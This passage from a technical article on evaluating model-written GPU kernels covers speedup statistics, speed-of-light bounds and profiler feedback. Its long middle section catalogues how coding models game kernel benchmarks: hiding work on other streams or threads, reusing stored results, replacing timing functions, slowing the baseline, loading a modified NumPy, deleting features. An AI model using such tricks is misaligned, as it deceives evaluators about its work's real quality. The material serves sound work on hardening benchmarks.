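The geometric mean also ignores how long each task runs. Suppose a program has one operation that takes 10 ms and another that takes 0.01 ms, and the new kernels have speedups of 0.8 and 4, respectively. The geometric mean is 1.79, but the program now takes about 12.5 ms instead of 10. *KernelBand* (2025), another kernel search system, adds up the running times over at least ten input shapes before dividing, so the large shapes count most. This is closer to what a user experiences if the program uses those shapes equally often.

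The average speedup can be below 1 even when most kernels are faster than the baseline. On Level 2, GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 baseline on 65% of tasks while averaging 0.85, so the other third must have averaged 0.62 or less. At least for this model and level, that doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' statement that most kernels are modestly slower than PyTorch. A user can also keep PyTorch wherever the new kernel is slower, and then the only loss is the time spent testing the slow kernels.

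The average speedup over correct kernels can also rise because slow kernels fail and drop out of it, as happened for GPT-5.5 at the stricter tolerance. The fast_p score includes failed kernels, but whether a kernel near the threshold counts as fast depends mostly on noise. A kernel exactly as fast as PyTorch has an even chance of counting towards fast_1. If a harness times PyTorch once and then times five such kernels, there is a 5 in 6 chance that at least one appears faster than PyTorch. Raising the threshold above the measured noise, to 1.05 for example, makes these false speedups much less likely to count.

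Neither score measures how much memory a kernel uses, and a faster kernel is useless if it no longer fits in memory alongside the rest of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels needed more memory than the original. PyTorch records peak memory without a profiler.

Finally, the number of attempts can matter more than the difference between two models. If a model's kernels have a speedup of 1.5 one time in five and 0.8 otherwise, a single attempt gives a geometric mean of 0.91. The fastest of five gives 1.22, because there is a 67% chance that at least one of them reaches 1.5. Both figures are valid, but the second applies only to a user who will generate five kernels, test them all and time the fastest again. The 0.88 for GPT-5.5 is already a best-of-five result, so a single attempt would on average do no better and probably worse.

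## What timings can and cannot say about the cause of a speedup

Careful timing can show that a softmax kernel takes a quarter of the baseline's time, but not why. The kernel may read the matrix once instead of five times, use less precise arithmetic, or leave part of the output unwritten. Without a profiler, an evaluator can rule out some causes by calculating the least time the hardware could take to do the work, and others by changing the task and timing it again.

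### The speed-of-light bound

A kernel has to do a certain number of arithmetic operations and move a certain number of bytes to and from main memory. The GPU can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the speed-of-light bound:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / memory bandwidth)

In the softmax example, moving the 134 MB takes 67 microseconds. If the same GPU does 20 trillion fp32 operations per second, the arithmetic takes about 8 microseconds even at ten operations per entry, so the lower bound on the runtime is 67 microseconds.

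For a matrix product, the bound depends on the precision. KernelBench's sample matrix product needs 17.2 billion operations and 268 MB of memory traffic. The traffic takes 134 microseconds, and the arithmetic takes 859 microseconds in fp32 or 107 in TF32, if TF32 is eight times as fast. The bound is the larger of the two times, which is 859 microseconds in fp32 and 134 in TF32. A kernel that finishes in 300 microseconds can't have done the whole product on the ordinary fp32 units, and it probably used the Tensor Cores. A kernel that takes 1,000 microseconds could have used either fp32 or TF32.

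The bound is only as accurate as the hardware figures behind it. PyTorch's *KernelAgent*, which describes agents that optimise Triton kernels with profiler data, reports 1.95 ms for a matrix-vector product on an H100. The kernel has to read 4.3 GB, so it moved about 2.2 TB/s. NVIDIA sells H100s with memory bandwidths of about 2 TB/s and 3.35 TB/s. The result would be impossible on the slower version and a third below the maximum on the faster one. A legitimate kernel can also beat the bound if an evaluator calculates the arithmetic rate for a locked clock and then lets the clock run faster.

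### A softmax in 20 microseconds

Suppose a harness reports 20 microseconds for a softmax candidate. The GPU can move 40 MB in that time, less than a third of what the task requires. Either the kernel skipped work, the timer missed some of it, or the cache replaced some of the traffic. A 50 MB cache could just about explain the result. In the best case it holds 50 MB of the input before the run and 50 MB of the output afterwards, which leaves 34 MB, or 17 microseconds. The evaluator can test each explanation with a clock:

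| Explanation | Experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The timer misses work | Launch the kernel 1,000 times, wait for the whole GPU to finish, and divide the total on the CPU's clock by 1,000 | The average is much longer than 20 microseconds |
| Data is in the cache | Rotate through 16 different inputs, 1.1 GB in all, with a separate output for each | The average rises to at least 67 microseconds |
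| The kernel skips work | With a timer that passed the first test, double the number of rows | The time grows by less than the 67 microseconds that the extra traffic needs |

Doubling the rows proves little if the contract fixes the shape, because the kernel may legitimately support only one size. In that case, the evaluator can fill the output with a marker value before each timed run and check that run's output afterward.

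The bound exposes only extreme cases. If a correct kernel takes 150 microseconds, one that skips half the work can finish in 75 and still be above the bound. Agarwal and colleagues found two broken softmax kernels, but only the one with a 283-fold speedup was impossibly fast.

### Honest kernels that beat the bound

A bound can also be too high, which makes a good kernel look fraudulent. For example, adding up separate bounds for the five steps of softmax gives four times the minimum for a fused kernel. Lin and colleagues avoid this mistake in SOLAR, the tool that calculates bounds for SOL-ExecBench. It traces the operators of the PyTorch reference, rewrites them as formulas over tensor indices, and counts only the bytes that a fully fused kernel must move. In their worked example, an attention projection followed by an addition, moving 126 MB would take 16 microseconds on a B200, but the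 arithmetic takes longer, so the bound is 60 microseconds.

Counting fused bytes can make the lower bound on runtime too low, because the intermediate results may not fit on the chip. SOLAR can account for the size of on-chip memory. Power limits can also keep a kernel from reaching the bound. A bound that no kernel can reach won't wrongly flag a kernel that does all the work, but it lets more skipped work go unnoticed.

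Mathematical shortcuts are harder to allow for. Multiplying a diagonal matrix by a dense one, both 4,096 by 4,096, needs 137 billion operations as an ordinary matrix product, or 6.9 ms in fp32. But all the entries off the diagonal are zero, so a kernel can instead multiply each row of the dense matrix by one number, which takes about 67 microseconds. In the original KernelBench experiments, a model-written kernel used this shortcut and was 13 times as fast as PyTorch. SOLAR uses only tensor shapes, so it can miss savings that depend on the values, such as stopping a cumulative product at the first zero, as GPT-5.5 did. Lin and colleagues therefore review both the kernel and the bound when a kernel is faster than the bound.

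### The SOL score

Lin and colleagues also use the bound to score kernels on a scale from 0 to 1:

S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

where T_k is the candidate's time and T_b the baseline's. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. With a bound of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a candidate that takes 75 scores 1 / (1 + 25/50), or 0.67. An incorrect kernel scores 0.

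The score still depends heavily on the baseline. A softmax kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.86 against the five-kernel version, which takes 268, but only 0.28 against a fused baseline that takes 80. NVIDIA hasn't published its scoring baselines. They can change, so a score is meaningful only for a particular release.

The case for such a score rests on the weak correlation mentioned earlier (r = 0.10, on logarithmic scales) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound. The correlation is weak because speedup multiplied by the kernel's remaining distance equals PyTorch's own distance from the bound, which varies widely between tasks. If PyTorch takes 100 times as long as the bound allows, a kernel with a speedup of 10 still takes 10 times as long. The low correlation is a reason not to compare speedups across tasks, but a user choosing between two softmax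 kernels can still compare them by speedup, because speedup and distance rank candidates in the same order on any single task.

Lin and colleagues validate the score, S, by its 0.98 correlation with f, the share of the gap between PyTorch and the bound that a kernel closes. This is weak evidence because the comparison uses PyTorch as the baseline, which makes S equal to 1 / (2 − f), so the two must rise together. They also write that kernels with a speedup of 3 closed anywhere from under 20% to over 80% of the gap. The lower figure is inconsistent with their own definition, under which a kernel that cuts the time to a third closes at least two thirds of the gap.

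### Experiments that stand in for counters

Timing a kernel at two sizes separates fixed overhead from throughput. If a softmax takes 72 microseconds on 4,096 rows and 139 on 8,192, the additional 4,096 rows took 67 microseconds, which leaves about 5 of the first 72 as overhead. That overhead may come from the launch, Python or memory allocation, and these two timings don't distinguish between them. The data should be much larger than the cache at both sizes, and timing a third size helps to show whether the kernel switches methods as the size grows.

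A finer sweep can show how many blocks run at once. Suppose a GPU has 132 multiprocessors and each can hold two blocks of this kernel. Then 264 equal blocks finish in one round, while 265 need a second, so the time jumps every 264 blocks. The width of these steps can be used to estimate occupancy, although the steps blur when some blocks take longer than others. The width doesn't show whether higher occupancy would make the kernel faster.

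Changing the data type from fp32 to bf16 halves the bytes moved. If memory traffic limits the softmax, its time should fall from about 67 to 34 microseconds, and if launch overhead dominates, it should hardly change. For matrix products, Tensor Cores also process bf16 about twice as fast as TF32, so a shorter time could come from either a memory limit or an arithmetic limit. The compiler may also produce different code for the new type, and many candidates don't accept 16-bit inputs.

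With access to the source code, the evaluator can remove a stage and time the code again. If the softmax takes just as long without its exponentials, the GPU was computing them while it waited for memory, and a faster exponential wouldn't help. However, the compiler may also delete earlier steps whose results were used only by the removed stage, so the time saved would include those steps too. Removing a stage that overlaps with others also saves less time than the stage takes on its own.

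A plain copy of the input to the output moves the same 134 MB as the softmax, and its time is a more realistic target than one calculated from the theoretical bandwidth. If the copy takes 75 microseconds and the candidate takes 78, there is little left to gain. If the candidate takes 150, something is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show what. Both have to start with the cache in the same state.

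### One elapsed time, several causes

Suppose a softmax candidate takes 134 microseconds, twice the bound. Register spills could add another 134 MB of traffic. Cache misses could add the same amount by forcing the kernel to read the matrix from main memory three times instead of once. Or occupancy could be so low that the kernel uses only half the bandwidth. All three give the same time, and doubling the number of rows doubles it in each case, so these timings can't show which one is the cause.

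Switching to bf16 can sometimes separate these causes. In the simplest case, a kernel that repeats reads drops from 134 microseconds to 67, because the reads shrink with the data. A kernel that spills fp32 variables would take about 100, because those variables keep their size. A kernel with low occupancy may still take 134 if each thread waits for one number at a time, whatever its size. But real kernels often have several of these problems together, and the bf16 version may no longer spill.

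A kernel's speed can have several causes at once. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, profiled their five entries to an MLSys 2026 conference contest on B200 GPUs. One kernel had register spills and an occupancy of about 16%, and about half of its memory traffic was unnecessary. In another entry, the stage that selects the highest scores took 55% of the GPU time on the largest input. An evaluator could have located that stage by timing the entry's two stages separately, but the profiler also showed that it ran as a single block and left nearly the whole GPU idle.

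Register spills alone can slow a kernel in different ways. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes spills that make threads wait, spills that use up memory bandwidth, and cases where high register use leaves room for too few threads. The paper's tool ignores spills that fit none of these patterns, because many spills are harmless.

Some differences between kernels don't affect their run time. Gai and colleagues compared two kernels for Swish, an activation function, that had the same 2.52x speedup and moved the same data. One compiled to 216 instructions and the other to 56. Memory traffic limited the speed of both, so the longer kernel ran its extra instructions while it was waiting for memory. The extra instructions still used power, and the shorter kernel needed 11.6% less energy.

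An evaluator also can't rely on timing to show which instructions ran. In *PTXBench*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked models for kernels that use specific instructions of new NVIDIA GPUs, then used Nsight Compute to count how often those instructions ran. On one attention task for the B200, 91.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts were correct, but only 10.4% were correct and ran at least one of the required instructions. The paper also warns that the counts don't show whether those instructions caused the speedup.

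That warning applies to profiler data in general. A counter records what happened during a run, but the evaluator still has to change something and time the kernel again to learn what affected its speed. In the *KernelAgent* matrix-vector example, the profiler data pointed to low occupancy. The first fix raised occupancy eightfold, but the time fell only from 9.52 to 6.80 ms. In another *KernelAgent* example, the agents judged a diagnosis of memory delays correct, but the fix they based on it made the kernel 37% slower.

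### Does profiler feedback lead to faster kernels?

If profiler data can reveal causes that timings can't, a model given that data should write faster kernels. Several published comparisons suggest that it does, but most of them also change something besides the feedback.

PyTorch's agents used profiler feedback and cut the matrix-vector product from 9.52 to 1.95 ms in eight rounds, while the same model without hardware feedback reached 3.20 ms. These timings don't show how much of the difference came from the profiler, because the agents that had it also had four workers per round, kept several of the best kernels and shared notes on what had failed, while the other run followed a single path. The comparison also covers only one kernel, and torch.compile took 2.09 ms without any agents.

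The contest entry's timings also can't show how much the profiler contributed, because no experiment removed only the profiler. When Shui and colleagues guided the work themselves, the kernels ran 1.12 to 29.68 times as fast as the contest's baselines. Kernels from a fully automatic search ran 0.27 to 14.54 times as fast as the baselines and were slower than the guided ones on all five tasks. But in the guided version, people had also selected reference code and switched models when progress stopped.

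*CudaForge* (2025) comes closer to identifying the cause of a speedup. Its kernels had an average speedup of 1.68 when a second model gave optimisation advice based on profiler data, and 1.22 when that model only helped to correct errors. The comparison can't separate the effect of the profiler data from the effect of receiving any optimisation advice at all.

The original KernelBench experiments made the most direct comparison of runtime feedback with and without a profile. Three models had ten attempts per task. In one condition, they saw compiler errors, test results and running times. In the other, they also saw PyTorch's profile, which lists the time per operator but no hardware counters. The table gives the share of tasks with a correct kernel faster than PyTorch, without and with the profile.

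| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% → 43% | 62% → 72% | 12% → 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% → 19% | 5% → 6% | 22% → 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% → 7% | 5% → 4% | 8% → 2% |

The profile helped R1, the strongest of the three models, on every level, but the two weaker models did worse with it on Level 3. Many of the differences are only a few tasks out of at most 100 per level. All three models are also far weaker than those of 2026.

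The 48-kernel comparison by Wang and colleagues was more tightly controlled, with the same model, hardware and random seeds throughout. The speedup was 1.20 without a profile, 1.22 with a random set of metrics, 1.31 with the best fixed set and 1.38 with metrics chosen for each kernel. Which metrics the model saw thus mattered more than whether it saw any. But the model had only one attempt, so without a profile it had no running times to learn from either. The paper also lists a fixed set at 1.22 in a second comparison, so a difference of a few percent between conditions may not mean much.

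Wang and colleagues also estimate how much a perfect choice of metrics could add. On 128 kernels, taking the best result from four sets of metrics gave 1.43, compared with 1.33 for the best single set. Some of that gain would appear even if all four sets were equally useful, because picking the best of several results favors those that did well by chance.

Gai and colleagues ran a longer search, with up to 900 candidates per task on 42 KernelBench tasks. A model that received only its code and error messages reached an average speedup of 3.35. Adding about 50 raw counters lowered the average to 1.77. When a set of programs translated the counters into specific advice, the average rose to 4.00. The search used running times to decide which kernel to improve next, so the condition without counters is close to what a black-box evaluator can offer.

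The gain from 3.35 to 4.00 comes partly from solving more tasks. The version with advice beat PyTorch on all 42 tasks. Without the profiler, the model beat PyTorch on 32, with an average speedup of about 4.9 on those tasks, and the other ten counted as a speedup of 1.

The harm from raw counters fits Wang and colleagues' finding that eight metrics were worse than four. Some developers already limit the profiling data their models see. *CuTeGen* (2026), a system that writes kernels with NVIDIA's CuTe library, gives its model a summary instead of raw profiler output. For matrix products, it withholds even the summary until the model has tried larger changes to the kernel's structure.

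Part of the benefit in Gai and colleagues' experiment may also come from lower precision. The most valuable advice was to use the Tensor Cores. This advice raised the speedup by an average factor of 6.25 on nine tasks. In the example they describe in detail, the model followed the advice by switching a matrix product to bf16. The change was acceptable under their correctness test, which had an absolute tolerance of 0.01, but it would violate a contract that requires fp32 accuracy.

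## Speedups that come from the measurement and not from the kernel

To time a candidate, a harness has to run its code, often in the same process as the clock, the reference and the comparison. The candidate can therefore raise its score without computing anything faster, for instance by doing its work while the clock isn't running. This is benchmark gaming, which many papers call reward hacking. Both terms suggest intent, which one can't infer from outputs and timings. Some of the cases below could equally be bugs that happened to raise the score.

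The problem drew wide attention in February 2025. Sakana AI had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of agents that writes CUDA kernels, and outside programmers found that some of its largest speedups were false because the kernels exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. The company's researchers later released robust-kbench, a revised benchmark that, according to Zhang and colleagues, adds checks by language models.

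Kevin, another project from 2025, used running times to train the model itself, as CUDA-L1 did. That makes a loophole more harmful, because training rewards the model each time it uses one. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system trained in a similar way. Its examples of hacks are calls to forbidden PyTorch operators, asynchronous work that the timer doesn't count, and altered benchmark settings.

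### Work outside the timed interval

The softmax candidate that launches its kernel on a second stream is a simple example. The evaluator records a correct result and an impossibly short time.

In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues also found agents that moved the work to a background Python thread. Others returned a placeholder that looked like a tensor but did no arithmetic until the harness compared it with the reference.

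If the harness waits for the whole GPU to finish before stopping the clock, the measured time includes work on other streams. A background thread can still submit work after that wait, so SOL-ExecBench also monitors the number of threads. It rules out the placeholders by rejecting any output that isn't an ordinary PyTorch tensor.

Waiting longer doesn't help if the timed run contains no work. One agent used a CUDA graph, a prepared launch that a program can replay. PyTorch records a graph on a separate stream, but the agent's kernel came from a library that hadn't been passed this stream, so the kernel ran once during the recording and never became part of the graph. That run filled the output buffer with correct results, and each timed replay did nothing. A programmer who forgot to pass on the stream would get the same behaviour, though Lin and colleagues describe it as a particularly sophisticated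 exploit. Filling the output with a marker value before a timed run exposes this too.

SOL-ExecBench also bans additional streams. Legitimate programs use them to run independent operations in parallel, so some candidates can't fully reproduce the torch.compile baseline they are scored against. Lin and colleagues accept this because large language-model kernels gain little from several streams. The ban is harder to justify for small kernels, since waiting for the whole GPU to finish exposes most hidden streams without penalizing legitimate ones. Checking for extra threads can also flag legitimate code, for example when a library starts a helper thread to compile code.

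### Results reused from an earlier run

A harness usually times many runs of the same task, so a candidate can compute the answer once and then return the stored result. The output is correct on every run. If the candidate returns the stored tensor itself, the time drops to a few microseconds.

The time looks more plausible if the candidate copies the stored result into a new tensor. In the softmax example, the copy moves as much data as a fused softmax and takes about as long. An evaluator who relied on the speed-of-light bound would mistake the copy for an excellent kernel.

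Some agents in SOL-ExecBench recognised a repeated input by its memory address. Copying the input before each run doesn't always change the address, because PyTorch often reuses the same memory. Lin and colleagues therefore shift the address by 256 bytes each time. But the copy still contains the same numbers, which a candidate could check for instead. It is safer to draw new random values for every timed run and compare some of the timed outputs with the reference. The GPU can generate the values while the clock isn't running.

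A candidate can also benefit from a result it didn't store itself. Scaling Intelligence Lab describes kernels that do no work but receive an output buffer that still contains the reference's correct answer. The evaluator can prevent this by running the candidate before the reference, or by overwriting the freed memory between the two runs.

Some reuse between runs is legitimate. A model's weights don't change while it serves users, so a good kernel may rearrange them once and keep the result. If the harness generates new weights for every run, either the kernel must repeat this preparation and every timing includes it, or the kernel uses the old weights and returns a wrong answer. The contract should therefore state which inputs stay fixed.

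New addresses cause a similar problem for CUDA graphs. A graph normally reads its inputs from the addresses used during recording, so a legitimate candidate has to copy them there first. SOL-ExecBench's reliance on PyTorch's memory allocator can also put kernels written outside PyTorch at a disadvantage on tasks that use more than half of the GPU's memory, because the allocator may keep freed memory for later use.

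### Changes to the harness

Python lets a program replace functions while it runs, so a candidate in the same process as the harness can make the clock always return zero. The harness then reports an infinite speedup. In SOL-ExecBench, 134 submissions replaced timing functions. That benchmark stores its tolerances in a file with each task's input sizes, and a candidate with write access could loosen them or overwrite the expected output.

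A candidate can also raise its reported speedup by slowing the baseline. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had one agent attack a benchmark's verifier while another repaired it. On a KernelBench task, an attacking agent that could read the harness's source made the baseline do extra work before each timed call, and the harness reported a speedup of 93,862×. None of 49 attempts by agents without access to the source used this trick. The candidate's own time looks normal, so the evaluator should compare the baseline's time with one measured before the candidate was loaded.

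Lin and colleagues check the memory addresses of critical timing functions before and after each run. If an address has changed, the candidate has probably replaced the function. The check covers only the functions on its list, so it also helps to time the baseline and compute the expected outputs in a process that the candidate can't access, and to make the harness's files read-only. SOL-ExecBench runs each submission in its own subprocess and prepares the reference outputs and timings separately.

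The candidate code can still tamper with a clock inside its own process. Timing from the parent process is safer, but it also includes the time the two processes spend communicating, so the harness has to run a short kernel many times per measurement to make that overhead negligible.

Isolation can break honest code too. Triton, for example, normally stores compiled kernels on disk, so it needs a writable directory. On KernelBench, repairs by Zhong and colleagues reduced the success rate of publicly reported exploits from 62% to zero, but they also blocked a standard PyTorch function for compiling CUDA code from a Python program. The procedure had tested the repairs only against the reference solution, which doesn't use that function. Testing them on several honest candidates written in different ways would probably have revealed the mistake.

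### Computation handed to a forbidden library

The softmax candidate that calls PyTorch's own softmax passes every check described so far and breaks only the contract. To detect it, the evaluator must check whether the candidate's own kernel does any of the computation.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) identifies six ways generated code faked a custom kernel or avoided using one. The paper's static check starts at the candidate's entry point and follows every name in the source code. At least one custom kernel must be reachable this way.

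*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) runs the code instead. It tests Triton kernels on hardware from several manufacturers, most of which lacks a suitable profiler. The harness runs the candidate normally, replaces its Triton kernel with an empty function, and runs it again. If the output is the same, the kernel didn't contribute to it. The table shows which of the six patterns each check should catch, based on how the check works.

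| What the candidate does | Following names in the source | Replay with the kernel disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the library and has no kernel | Caught | Caught |
| Defines a kernel but never calls it | Caught | Caught |
| Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Missed | Caught |
| Runs the kernel but ignores its result | Missed | Caught |
| Uses a kernel only to copy the library's result | Missed | Missed |
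| Uses a kernel only to add zeros or multiply by ones | Missed | Missed |

The replay misses the last two patterns because disabling the kernel changes the output. Timing the replay would help, because a candidate that takes almost as long without its kernel spends most of its time in the library. Tehrani and colleagues instead have GPT-5 read the code of every candidate that passes the static check.

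The replay also fails to detect partial use of a library. One submission to KernelGenBench computed the individual terms of a Huber loss in Triton, then used PyTorch to sum or average them. A scan of the source for forbidden calls caught it. KernelGenBench requires a complete Triton replacement, but the same scan would reject a valid submission under a contract that allows library reductions.

The replay can also raise a false alarm if the second run receives the same output buffer with the first run's result still in it, because a kernel that does the computation then appears unnecessary. Overwriting the buffer between runs avoids this. The harness must also be able to replace the kernel, which is easy for a Triton function in Python but harder for compiled code. Lin and colleagues found submissions that contained machine code disguised as text and loaded it at run time. A rule against precompiled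 code stops this, but it also excludes people who have legitimate reasons to distribute their kernels in compiled form.

### How often evaluators find gaming

Published rates measure different things, so they can't be ranked against one another. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, reports on live competitions for AMD kernels that included both people and coding agents.

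| Source | What it counts | Gaming found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Submissions by optimising agents | 589 of about 4,060 | 14.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fast kernels that passed the stricter tests | 4 of 453 | 0.9% |
| Baslak and colleagues, before KernelGuard | Competition submissions | 4,889 of 141,800 | 3.45% |
| Baslak and colleagues, with KernelGuard | Competition submissions | 152 of 40,998 | 0.37% |

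The total of about 4,060 for SOL-ExecBench follows from the published percentages. The largest group, with 259 submissions, calculated in lower precision and converted the result back. This group also depends most on the contract, since Lin and colleagues allow lower precision on some tasks if the output stays within a tight tolerance. Without this group, the share falls to about 8%. Another 100 submissions hid work on other streams, and 67 reused stored results.

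The 14.5% is a share of submissions, and agents could submit many versions for the same task. One successful trick may therefore account for several submissions, so the figure isn't the probability that an agent will cheat on a task. It also includes only what the automatic checks and a language-model judge found.

The 453 kernels in KernelBench-Verified beat the TF32 baseline and passed the hidden input tests. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, then judged their source code, and both flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues sometimes call all six confirmed hacks, but their manual review cleared two as legitimate optimisations for a fixed shape, which leaves four.

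Two of the four are the hinge loss with its targets on the wrong axis and the cumulative product that stops at zero. The third replaces a normalisation step with a constant, which is correct unless a cluster in the data is empty. The fourth starts a recurrent network from zeros instead of random numbers and is only 2% faster. None of them interferes with the timing, and the hinge loss error in particular could be an ordinary indexing mistake.

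The count of four faulty kernels is probably too low. Claude alone flagged another eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose errors stayed within the tolerance. Adding them gives 12 of 453, or 2.6%.

KernelGuard combines fixed rules for source code, a minimum plausible running time and a language-model judge. The share of hacked submissions fell by a factor of about nine after Baslak and colleagues introduced it. At the earlier rate, the period after its introduction would have had about 1,400 hacked submissions instead of 152, so chance can't explain the fall.

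However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things may have changed within the 32 days. If a few agents had sent thousands of hacked submissions and then stopped, the rate would have fallen without KernelGuard. The abstract that gives these figures also doesn't describe how the organisers identified hacked submissions. If they relied on KernelGuard's own verdicts, any hacked submission it missed would count as honest in both periods, and a shift to harder-to-detect tricks would look like an improvement. An independent review of a random sample from each period would address this.

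KernelGenBench gave each model up to five attempts at each of 210 operators, without feedback from earlier attempts. The checks rejected two of Claude Opus 4.5's numerically correct kernels (about 2%), five of GPT-5.2's (about 6%), seven of Claude Opus 4.6's (about 6%) and eight of GPT-5.4's (about 10%). These counts are too small to rank the models, but they show that such shortcuts appear even when models are not shown a score.

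Zhong and colleagues asked two models to cheat KernelBench's original verifier and gave them no hints. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%. These figures measure how vulnerable the verifier was, not how often either model cheats in normal use.

### Patches to whole repositories

Optimising an existing code base gives a model more ways to game the measurement, because it can edit many files instead of submitting one function. GSO (General Software Optimization) tests models on real repositories such as NumPy. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the speedup from a human expert's patch.

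Shetty and Jain (2025) added a tool, HackDetector, to find patches that pass without a real improvement. It looks for interference with the test environment, code fitted to the tests, and features removed to save time. For each patch, it gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short set of criteria. GPT-5 judges each patch several times independently, and the majority decides. The confidence value is the majority's share of the votes, so four votes out of five give 0.8.

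Voting helps against random mistakes. If each vote were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But all the votes come from the same model with the same criteria. If the criteria are misleading, every vote may be wrong in the same way, with a confidence of 1.

HackDetector flagged 30% of attempts on average across the models that Shetty and Jain tested. Some of these failed the correctness tests, but 18% of all attempts passed the tests and were flagged. For OpenAI's o3, that figure was as high as 30%. The speedup requirement removed most of the flagged attempts that had passed the tests, leaving between 1% and 5% of attempts. These results are from November 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

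In the clearest case, o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at start-up. The file made the tests load a copy of NumPy that o3 had modified, instead of the copy it was supposed to optimise. An evaluator would see correct outputs and a large speedup, but both would come from code outside the repository. The evaluator could detect this by checking where Python loaded NumPy from, or by installing the patched repository in a clean environment. However, a clean environment would also break a legitimate patch that relied on an undeclared dependency.

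A patch by GPT-5 is harder to classify. It sped up NumPy's exponential function for fp16 numbers with a table of all 65,536 possible values, and it replaced NumPy's public function with a Python wrapper that lacked some of its normal behaviour. Shetty and Jain count the patch as gaming. The table itself would be a legitimate optimisation if the contract covered only the numerical result, because a complete table can give the right answer for every fp16 input and programmers often use tables to save time.

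In another case, a Gemini model sped up the creation of data models in Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, by deleting the code that registered them. Some of those data models could then no longer be saved to disk, and the tests didn't check for this. Running the repository's complete test suite may catch such a loss, but only if it includes a test for the missing feature.

### What reading the code can show

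A static scan takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It finds forbidden calls, unused kernels and known ways of replacing a timing function. It can't reliably find names that the program constructs at run time or code hidden in encoded text. Language-model judges can recognise patterns that no rule covers, such as a kernel that only adds zeros, and can compare the code with the mathematical task.

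Reading the source code can't show whether an output buffer contains an old answer or whether a kernel became part of a CUDA graph, because both depend on the run. A reader might suspect either problem, but the evaluator has to overwrite the buffer and run the code to find out.

Judges also disagree with one another. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the two models gave the same verdict on 411 of 453 kernels (91%), but most of these were kernels that both accepted. At least one model flagged 48 kernels, and both flagged only six of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.19.

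The human reviewers overturned two of those six verdicts because the judges had been instructed to check whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs and not just the tested shapes, whereas the benchmark allows kernels for one fixed shape. An evaluator should give the judge the same contract that the kernel's author received.

Zhong and colleagues found better agreement between people and a judge in an audit of tasks that agents solve in a terminal. People checked the first 49 tasks on which the judge had confirmed at least one hack and found no false alarms, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6% among such tasks. But the agents had been told to cheat, and the judge classified 75% of the 4,848 successful runs as hacks.

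False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose a judge flags 90% of hacks and 2% of honest kernels. If 75% of the kernels are hacks, fewer than 1% of its alarms are false. If only 1% are hacks, about 69% of its alarms are false. So even if a judge works well in an attack experiment, most of the kernels it rejects in an ordinary search may be honest.

These human checks covered only code that a judge had flagged. Shetty and Jain also refined HackDetector by validating hundreds of the hacks it had detected. Such reviews can reduce false alarms, but they don't show how many hacks the judge missed. An evaluator could estimate that by having people review a random sample of accepted candidates, or by adding known hacks to the pool and counting how many the judge finds.

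Running a judge on every submission also takes a lot of compute. Baslak and colleagues turn the judge's high-confidence findings into fixed rules, which take less compute and are easier for people to check. But a rule based on a false alarm will repeatedly reject legitimate code, so each new rule needs to be tested on correct kernels first.

Tehrani and colleagues' evaluation tool gives the model feedback on why it flagged a kernel and how to avoid the problem. This helps a model that has misunderstood the contract, but it could also help a model find a version of the same trick that the judge doesn't recognise. The final evaluation should therefore include checks whose results the model has never seen.

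The Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends that people carefully inspect high-scoring kernels, even after all automatic checks. Lin and colleagues require human review before a kernel can become a new baseline. Both policies focus review on the results that matter most, but a false speedup of 1.1x is unlikely to attract attention. Also reviewing a few random kernels with ordinary speedups would partly close that gap.

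## Kernels fitted to the tested configurations

A kernel can do all its own work inside the timed interval and still be slow or wrong at a size that nobody tested. Whether this is a fault depends on the contract.

In the softmax example, the contract fixes the matrix at 4,096 by 4,096, so a kernel may use loops written for exactly 4,096 entries. This specialisation is ordinary engineering. If the contract instead allowed rows of any length, the kernel would need a second path for rows that don't fit in on-chip memory. If that path were slow or wrong and the tests never reached it, the kernel would be overfitted to the tests.

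### Specialisation and its limits

Some projects openly specialise their kernels, which is no loss to a user who needs only the shapes those kernels were written for. *KernelArc* (2026), which describes a system of kernel-writing agents, labels its result for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix product as specific to that shape. In *JustGoal* (2026), each of 36 sessions optimised a kernel for a single shape. The kernels from sessions with Claude Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models tested, averaged 1.18 times the speed of the reference kernels.

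KernelBench-Verified keeps the shapes fixed to allow such specialisation, and Zhang and colleagues use one of GPT-5.5's kernels to show the benefit. The task is a convolution followed by five smaller steps over 64 channels. The kernel's loop always runs 64 times, so the compiler can write out all 64 passes in advance and keep intermediate values in registers. The kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. If the loop length were known only at run time, the compiler couldn't do this, and variables might spill to main memory.

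This is a good argument for fixing the shape in a benchmark that specifies only one. It is weaker as a general rule, because a program can compile a separate version of a kernel for each input size it receives, as Triton programs often do. The kernel then keeps its fixed loops and still accepts other shapes.

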